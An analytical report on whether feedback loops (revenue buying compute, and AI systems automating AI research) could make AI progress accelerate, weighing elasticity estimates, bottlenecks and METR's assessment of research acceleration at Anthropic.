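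The following estimate of g uses rounded figures for illustration and is not a published result. Computing power from chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, but Cunningham and colleagues cite one of 3-fold a year for pretraining. Multiplying the two gives a roughly tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 166 a little over a year later, or about 15 points a year. So a tenfold increase in effective computing power goes with about 15 points, or 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. Algorithmic efficiency is by definition interchangeable with computing power, so ten times the chips should give the same 15 points without algorithmic progress.

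Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in the year to September 2026, while the best score rose by about 15 points. Rounded again, that is a tenfold rise in revenue per 15 points. Ten times the computing power therefore goes with 15 more points and ten times the revenue, which buys ten times as many chips. The gain is about 1, which is the threshold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the revenue trend as one of three ways to predict when AI will automate coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

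Other reasonable inputs give gains from 0.4 to 1.1:

| Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rounded figures above | 1.0 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, not 3-fold | 1.1 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 0.7 |
| Revenue grows 4.5-fold a year, not 12-fold | 0.7 |
| Both of these changes | 0.4 |
| Original figures, but computing spending rises only 0.63 per cent for each 1 per cent of revenue | 0.6 |

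The 2.5-fold figure is an estimate for pretraining at the largest scale, and the 10-fold figure is the highest that Cunningham and colleagues list for algorithmic progress. The 4.5-fold figure is the middle of the range that 80,000 Hours gives for revenue growth at frontier companies. The last row uses Anthropic's own record from a year in which its revenue rose twelvefold and its computing bill rose 4.8-fold.

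A gain of 0.6 would be too weak to cause a runaway by itself, but other loops add to it. In the economists' model, progress accelerates if three terms add up to more than 1. The first is the loop in which AI improves algorithms, the second is the loop calculated here, extended to include data as well as training compute, and the third is revenue that speeds up algorithmic progress by buying chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. If the terms were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, they would add up to 1.1, enough for a runaway, even though each loop would fade by itself. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate the two terms that involve revenue, which would require five more elasticities, and they expect those loops to be slower.

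### Why the product is not a causal estimate

The calculation multiplies two correlations, but the loop's strength depends on how much extra revenue a company would earn because it had more computing power. The correlations don't isolate this effect, because several other things were pushing revenue up at the same time.

Adoption is probably the largest cause of revenue growth other than better models. Even if Anthropic had stopped improving its models in late 2025, many businesses would still have been discovering them, training staff to use them and moving from trials to full use. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026. According to the retention figure Rijo gives, revenue from existing customers rose to about nine times its level a year earlier. Neither figure separates growth due to better models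 from growth due to more people learning to use existing ones.

A high score does not guarantee sales. OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months while it had one of the two highest-scoring models in the world. Landymore reports that insiders blamed customers who had not increased their spending. The launch of GPT-5.6 earlier in the year had coincided with a 35 per cent jump in the company's run rate within a quarter. Anthropic's most capable model, Fable 5, was also not its bestseller. Billing data from the payment-card company Ramp, which Willison reproduces, show that in July 2026 Fable 5 accounted for 8 per cent of customers' spending on Anthropic's models and the cheaper Opus 4.8 for 28 per cent.

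More computing power can also raise revenue without making the model more capable. A company that is short of chips has to turn customers away or slow their service, so renting more chips lets it sell more of the same model. This effect strengthens the loop until the company can serve everyone who wants the model.

Competition weakens the link between capability and revenue, because customers keep part of the benefit. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. These reductions offset about a tenth of the growth from higher use. A rival can cause such price cuts without affecting the quality of Anthropic's models.

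The last link, from revenue to chips, is just as unstable. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent and its computing bill 76 per cent, an elasticity of about 1.5, compared with 0.63 over the whole year. Part of the increase in the bill came from higher prices, so the quantity of computing power rose by less than 76 per cent. Over decades, falling prices have strengthened the loop. 80,000 Hours cites research in which each doubling of investment in chips produced about five times as much computing power, but that long-run gain doesn't help a buyer who needs chips this quarter.

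Construction delays could offer a cleaner test of the effect of computing power. If two similar data centres were due in the same month and a flood held up one of them, the difference in the owners' later models and sales would come from computing power alone. AI companies have the records to look for such cases, but outsiders don't.

### Waiting for chips and power

Turning revenue into new data centres takes years, whereas Cursor can turn users' reactions into a new version of Tab in two hours. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic's April 2026 deal with Google and Broadcom supplies about 3.5 gigawatts of chips from 2027 through 2031. Training a model on those chips and selling it adds more time. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so a deal of this size also depends on power stations and grid connections that the AI company does not control.

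Renting computing power at short notice makes the cycle faster but more expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion this way, equal to about half of its computing bill for the third quarter, and told investors that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. That premium is the most direct evidence in its accounts that chips and data centres are scarce.

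Anthropic's contracts make its near-term spending unusually easy to predict. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due in the twelve months from October 2026, which is 1.8 times the current annual rate of spending. A total of $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, so payments after the first twelve months average about $116 billion a year. Unless Anthropic signs many more contracts, its spending will grow far more slowly than it did in the past year, when it grew 4.8-fold, though cheaper chips would let capacity grow faster than spending.

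Some of this capacity may not arrive on time. About $214 billion of the commitments, nearly a quarter, come with termination rights or with conditions such as the partner's financing, site readiness and regulatory approval, which local opposition can delay. Anthropic also warned investors that some partners borrow to build, so tighter credit could delay capacity, reduce it or make it more expensive. Forecasters can therefore read the planned growth of computing power from contracts a year or more ahead, with errors mostly from construction and credit. Revenue is harder to forecast, and OpenAI missed its own expectations by a fifth within a single quarter.

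### How large the loop can get

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $118 billion, about 0.4 per cent of annual US output of just over $30 trillion. Another tenfold increase would raise the two companies' share to about 4 per cent, and one after that to about 40 per cent. Their customers are worldwide, but a market four times as large would delay the limit set by the size of the economy by only about a year at Anthropic's latest growth rate.

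If investment in computing power multiplies each year while the economy grows by a few per cent, it must eventually slow down or make up most of the economy. Long before that, AI companies would be competing with everyone else for electricians, electricity and loans. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and broader economic growth among the possible limits on computing power.

AI could greatly raise the ceiling on chip spending in the long run by making the economy grow faster. 80,000 Hours cites a model from Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year, since factories could then build the robots that work in them. But that is still far below the present growth rate of computing power, so the share of output spent on chips would still have to level off. If AI can only do work on a computer, the ceiling is lower,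 because at some point another chip earns less than it costs.

This limit applies more to the present growth rate than to the final level of AI capability. The economy is large enough for AI revenue to grow tenfold from here, which on the rough figures above would correspond to another 15 points on the index. Two more tenfold increases after that would require AI to produce a large part of everything people buy.

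### Whether the demand is real

A sceptic can accept the revenue figures and still doubt that customers get their money's worth. Programming is Anthropic's main market, yet Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. 80,000 Hours concedes that investors do not seem to expect faster economic growth. On the sceptic's view, companies are buying AI because their competitors are, and they will cut back once finance departments check whether it saves money.

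METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to join a study that might require them to work without it. Small gains can also justify large spending. If a programmer costs an employer $200,000 a year, working 4 per cent faster is worth about $8,000. If the two companies' revenue equals 0.4 per cent of American output, the benefits needed to justify it are small enough to be hard to find in national statistics. Today's revenue could therefore reflect real benefits even if productivity figures are weak. Weak figures are much stronger evidence against forecasts of another hundredfold increase in revenue, which would require benefits too large to overlook.

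Another doubt arises because some suppliers finance their own customers. According to InterCapital, Amazon committed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If Amazon invests the full amount, its own money could cover up to a third of that spending. Amazon's cloud revenue would then be higher than outside demand alone would make it, and a fall in AI valuations would hurt Amazon as both an investor and a supplier.

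Such deals inflate the supplier's sales more than the AI company's. Amazon's investment doesn't count as revenue for Anthropic, and Anthropic's 11,900 large customers are too many to be explained by deals with a few suppliers. Some of those customers may be start-ups spending investors' money, but the accounts don't show how many. The $3.9 billion in cash from operations is better evidence that the loop can pay for itself, because it excludes money from Anthropic's investors. But it is less than a tenth of the current annual cost of Anthropic's computing power.

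## AI systems doing AI research: how strong the loop must be

Chips and data centres take years to arrive, but a company can use a better training algorithm on the chips it already owns. If AI systems found those algorithms, each improvement would also make them better at finding the next one. Many people who expect a takeoff have this loop in mind. They call its runaway form a software intelligence explosion, because it would need no new hardware.

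### The condition for a runaway

Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers into one quantity called research effort. More capable models increase this effort, and more effort improves the algorithms faster.

Let d be the direct effect of existing algorithms on the pace of improvement, expressed as an elasticity. Let b be the elasticity of algorithmic improvement with respect to research effort, u the elasticity of effort with respect to capability, and c the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. With outside inputs fixed, progress speeds up by itself if

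d + b × u × c > 1

Subtracting d from both sides and dividing by 1 − d, which is positive if past discoveries alone can't sustain growth, gives

[b / (1 − d)] × u × c > 1

The left-hand side is the loop gain. The economists call b / (1 − d) the return to research. It compares how much extra effort adds with how quickly the work gets harder.

### Estimating each link

The parameters b and d are hard to observe separately, but the return to research, b/(1 − d), can be calculated from growth rates. Growing effort raises the growth rate of efficiency in proportion to b. Rising difficulty lowers it in proportion to 1 − d and to how fast efficiency is growing. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the two effects must have cancelled out, so the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

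The economists take their figure for efficiency growth, a threefold yearly gain in pretraining, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They calculate growth in effort by averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each, assuming that companies buy inputs in proportion to what they contribute. The spending shares are not public, but staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold, so the economists put growth in effort at threefold too. The return to research is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

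The capability link, c, is the best measured. The economists assume that an increase in algorithmic efficiency is equivalent to the same proportional increase in training compute, then measure how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with compute across models. Scores rise by about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

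The economists define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score, so u is roughly the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. There is almost no direct evidence on u. In a note, two of the economists at METR call the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent found

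If the return to research is 1 and c is 6.5, the condition becomes 1 × u × 6.5 > 1, so u must exceed 0.154. This means each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any uplift. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers put their uplift at about fourfold. If 16 points multiplied productivity by four, each point raised it by 9 per cent (the sixteenth root of four is 1.09), and the loop gain is (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 = 0.56. A gain of 1 over the same 16 points would have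 required a nearly twelvefold uplift.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it is the engineers' own estimate. It also covers only people's productivity, whereas research effort includes computing power, which doesn't increase when engineers work faster. The economists cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. If people made up a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift would raise total effort only 1.6-fold, and the gain would be about 0.19.

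But 9 per cent is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If the first 8 points brought an uplift of 1.5 and the next 8 multiplied it by 2.7, again making four in total, the gain over the later points would be about 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to keep rising because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which barely raised it.

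Another way to estimate u is from spending. If companies spend sensibly, u equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates from 2023 put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. If it is 0.3, u passes 0.154 once AI researchers take up just over half of the research budget. If it is 0.15, u stays just below 0.154 even if they take up the whole budget. No company publishes the share, but it is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

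The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table applies the economists' method to the range of estimates they list, keeping growth in effort at threefold, c at 6.5 and the effect of each ECI point at 9 per cent.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% | 0.2 |
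| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, the value used above) | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% | 0.6 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

The gain in the bottom row, which would mean that the runaway has already begun, is probably too high. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, each doubling of efficiency accounts for less of the observed rise in ECI scores, so c must be lower. With the rough figures used for the revenue loop (15 points a year, with chips growing 3.3-fold), c falls to about 4.3 and the gain to 0.8.

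So the best available estimate is that the gain is below 1 and rising, but the uncertainty range includes values above 1. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Returns to software research

The return to research is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done on it doubles. Economists have studied it for longer than the other links because studying it doesn't require AI to do any of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need only a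 month and a half, and progress speeds up. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

If AI does all the research, the threshold is a return of 1, where each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice the work of the one before. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of researchers, so u × c is at least 1, compared with 0.56 under the fourfold estimate of uplift. Full automation would therefore raise the loop gain to at least the return to research, provided the extra researchers have everything else they need.

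Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated the return from one series for progress and another for research input. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its rating gains since 2013 into equivalent gains in speed, which gave them 255 data points, and measured research input by the number of tests that contributors ran each day. The return that made the observed progress most likely, given those inputs, was 0.83.

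For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they used the number of people publishing papers in each field as the input. With so little data, their estimates depend partly on their starting assumptions. The table also includes a newer estimate for language models, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates from the growth of efficiency and of staff at AI companies.

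| Software | Return to research | Range (90 or 95%) | Research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests per day |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Authors of papers |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Authors of papers |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Authors of papers |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Authors of papers |
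| Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Company staff |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, and nearly all the ranges include 1. The language-model figure is also less certain because Tadepalli divided one growth rate by another, as Cunningham and colleagues did. For Stockfish, this method gives 0.55 / 0.23 = 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. The method is reliable only when progress and research have both settled into steady growth. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, and language models have had sudden jumps too.

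Even a long data series may contain little useful information. Erdil and colleagues also examined the productivity of the whole US economy, using 67 yearly figures. Because productivity and the number of researchers had risen almost in parallel, the data carried about as much information on their separate effects as three independent observations. The team could not statistically rule out that the researchers had made no difference.

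Forethought starts from the same software estimates but puts the return for AI higher, between 1 and 4. It adjusts for improvements made after pretraining, which multiply the gains from pretraining, and for new abilities that efficiency figures leave out. Each adjustment is an informed guess and might raise the return by up to a factor of two. Forethought then lowers the range to 0.5–2 for the case in which computing power stops growing.

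Progress could still be fast with a return below 1. If software doubles in the first month after full automation and the return is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, would take about 300 days. The return determines whether growth keeps accelerating, but the initial pace depends on how much research effort automation adds.

### More researchers and better ones

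Most of these models treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer-science students could match the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency determines how much work AI can do on tasks it has already mastered, and capability determines what share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people must still do hold research back, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

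The efficiency return is 1.07, as shown in the table. To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how human working time is distributed across METR's tasks, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of this progress due to growing compute, Tadepalli got a capability return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

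In 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is a more robust result. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

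The most valuable measurement for predicting whether this loop will run away is how much less computing power AI companies need each year for the same work. The companies could measure this today. But Tadepalli's model covers only the replacement of human thinking by AI thinking, and leaves out the possibility that research runs short of something else.

### Scarce experimental compute

If thinking can't replace experiments, a million new AI researchers will mostly be waiting for chips on which to test their ideas.

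Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace one with the other, it should buy far more compute per employee, and these companies did. Each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58 per cent more research compute per employee. Any figure above 1 means that compute and researchers are substitutes, so more researchers can make up for a lack of chips.

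The result reverses if progress depends on the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, the estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers doesn't help without adding experiments. The loop could then run away only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed human staff would also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

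Neither estimate is strong, because both rest on 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same every year, which makes the second estimate especially fragile.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. This helps if researchers can learn what they need by training a model of some fixed ability, because a tenfold gain in efficiency then lets the same chips run ten times as many experiments. It doesn't help if each experiment must use a hundredth as much computing as the latest full training run, because the company will use the gain to train a more capable model, and the full run will need as many chips as before. According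 to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in step with frontier training runs, but it is unclear whether they must.

Forethought also expects abundant AI labour to get more out of each experiment by catching bugs beforehand, stopping hopeless runs early and extrapolating from small models to large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But predicting how a known design will perform when enlarged is easier than finding which of many new designs will work at full size.

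Companies could narrow this dispute cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A better but more expensive test would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of each.

### Limits on parallel work

Even with unlimited chips, researchers have to divide up the work. The standard equation allows for some duplication of effort, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them, test them and start again, and they can't do all of this at once.

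AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. The researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their discoveries.

Trammell proposes treating the ability to coordinate parallel work as a technology that improves over time. If it improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it lags somewhat, an explosion still happens but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Data on past returns to research can't distinguish between these outcomes, because they come from years when staff grew two- or threefold, while full automation could multiply the number of researchers by thousands.

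AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with everything the old ones know and can share code and results instantly. Trammell expects this to greatly increase how many can usefully work together, but there would still be a limit. The limit also applies only to gains from adding researchers. If each new model has better judgement than the last, progress can speed up even if their number stays the same.

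No one has measured the point at which adding AI agents to a research problem stops helping. Trammell suggests looking for it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time. Holding the time fixed would separate the effect of crowding from the rising difficulty of the research.

### Algorithms that need large scale

Each calculation so far has assumed that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found strong evidence against this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated that pretraining efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions from those years and could account for a gain of less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for inventions they hadn't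 tested brought the total to about 76-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that help more as models grow. The largest was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the gain from switching to early Transformers was 352-fold. Balancing model size better against the amount of training text multiplied that by another 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold, including smaller improvements, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

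This is a serious problem for forecasts of an explosion on fixed hardware, because part of the progress credited to better algorithms came from growth in compute, which would stop. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a model in which better algorithms increase capability only until their quality matches the available compute. With 100 units of compute, raising the quality of algorithms from 10 to 100 makes an AI system ten times as capable, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

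The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older design used as the baseline. In a series of ever larger models that all share one modern design, the efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, while the advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. A forecaster could therefore use the same models to estimate a return to research that is well above zero or one that is zero.

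The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Few researchers have worked out how best to enlarge an LSTM, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had treated such effects as negligible, based on a statistical fit to published models. A controlled comparison is better evidence that the effect exists, though not of its size in frontier models.

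One reply is that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because their compute budgets were growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of what they have, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues think this could still allow a rapid acceleration. Another reply, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is that better algorithms may bring larger gains on a fixed compute budget when that budget is large. If so, a company that froze its compute at today's level would have more room to improve than experiments on tiny models suggest.

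Some inventions show their value only at large scale. If a shortage of compute led AI systems doing research to rely on small experiments, they might discard an invention as important as the Transformer.

### The time needed to retrain

A new idea about pretraining doesn't improve the AI systems doing the research until someone has trained a model that uses it, which can take months. Forethought answers that companies can make some improvements without a new pretraining run, for example through shorter fine-tuning or better software around the model. They can also use part of each gain in efficiency to finish sooner. If training takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company could make the next run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute. Repeating this would give runs of 60, 20, 7 days and so on, adding up to 90 days.

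The calculation holds only if the 30-fold gains arrive in time. At a threefold improvement a year, a 30-fold gain takes about three years. The AI systems doing the research would have to find the second gain within weeks and the third within days, and experiments would have to speed up by as much.

Ord showed that a minimum length for each trip around the loop rules out a true singularity, but growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if the pace of improvement is proportional to A × log A, A grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date. The need to retrain is therefore a good reason to expect a slower takeoff, but a weak argument that none will happen. Forecasters can use the length of companies' training runs to help estimate how fast a takeoff would be and when it would happen.

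### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise speeding up programs with little human help. The same is true of mathematics and much other programming. Business plans and diagnoses are harder to check, and the data for learning such skills may be scarce.

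The economists express the difference by adding a term for how the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. Suppose the total elasticity of improvement with respect to efficiency is 1.1, so progress in algorithms is accelerating. If each 1 per cent gain in efficiency also makes the next gain 0.3 per cent less useful for broad work, the sum for broad capabilities is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, and progress in them slows down even as progress in algorithms speeds up. Someone tracking economic growth could then miss the acceleration, while coding benchmarks could lead people to expect an economic boom that doesn't come. Narrow gains might still spread, for example if AI researchers discovered a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

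The same unevenness within AI research can produce a growth spurt. In the earlier example, a training process has two equal parts and AI can improve only one of them. At first, a 1 per cent improvement to that part cuts the total cost by about 0.5 per cent. Once AI has made that part ten times as efficient, the total has fallen from 100 units to 55, of which the improved part accounts for only 5. Another 1 per cent improvement to it then cuts the total by only 0.09 per cent. If the loop gain was 1.2 at the start and nothing else changed, it would now be 0.22.

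An experiment by METR suggests that easy improvements can run out quickly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' early gains cost little, but that progress roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. Human work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, and a more capable model might find improvements that these agents couldn't.

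The measured loop gain could be above 1 during a spurt, just as it would be at the start of a lasting takeoff. To tell the two apart, a company would have to record which parts of its training process AI is improving and how much of the total cost those parts still make up. If AI speeds up the code that runs on the chips but contributes little to new model designs, the share of the cost it can still reduce will shrink, and the company can predict the slowdown before the overall growth rate drops.

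## AI systems doing AI research: what has been measured

The least well-supported part of the loop gain estimate was the extra research effort that a more capable model brings, because companies keep nearly all the evidence on it private. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to some of its records to assess whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the models are probably improving about twice as fast as before and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The evidence for the doubling is much stronger than the evidence that AI caused most of it.

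### What METR could see

METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, which matter because a model can help with research well before customers see it. METR could date such a model from the day most employees got to use it (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

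METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse requests for data. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### From 15 to 29 points a year

METR measured progress on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This version uses Epoch's statistical method but covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's model cards. Few benchmarks link the private scores to the public ones, so a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch's.

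In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) estimates from METR's graph that Anthropic's scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025. That is about 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

METR gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that ratio. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how benchmark difficulty is distributed. When METR varied such choices, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

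METR judges, based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled. It would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, and the team was not unanimous.

Training compute could explain the steeper line only if its growth had sped up, because multiplying compute by the same factor every year adds about the same number of index points each year. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, which had Anthropic's internal compute figures, "confidently" ruled this explanation out.

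### The guess about AI's share

METR's subjective guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though METR thinks other factors played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR had no decisive evidence on the question, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

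If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in forecasts that they moved earlier largely because of METR's findings. The figure combines a measurement that could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 2.9 with a guess that nobody outside Anthropic can check.

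Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR therefore cannot publish the estimates it saw of growth in algorithmic efficiency, which was the most useful number in Tadepalli's simulations for predicting whether the feedback loop will run away.

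*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This bears directly on the dispute over experimental compute, but because of the redactions readers can't tell whether METR found that labour can replace experiments or only that Anthropic currently has enough chips. Anthropic justifies the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the redacted evidence is strong.

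### A threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold has two conditions. First, Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

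In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two times and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the twofold threshold.

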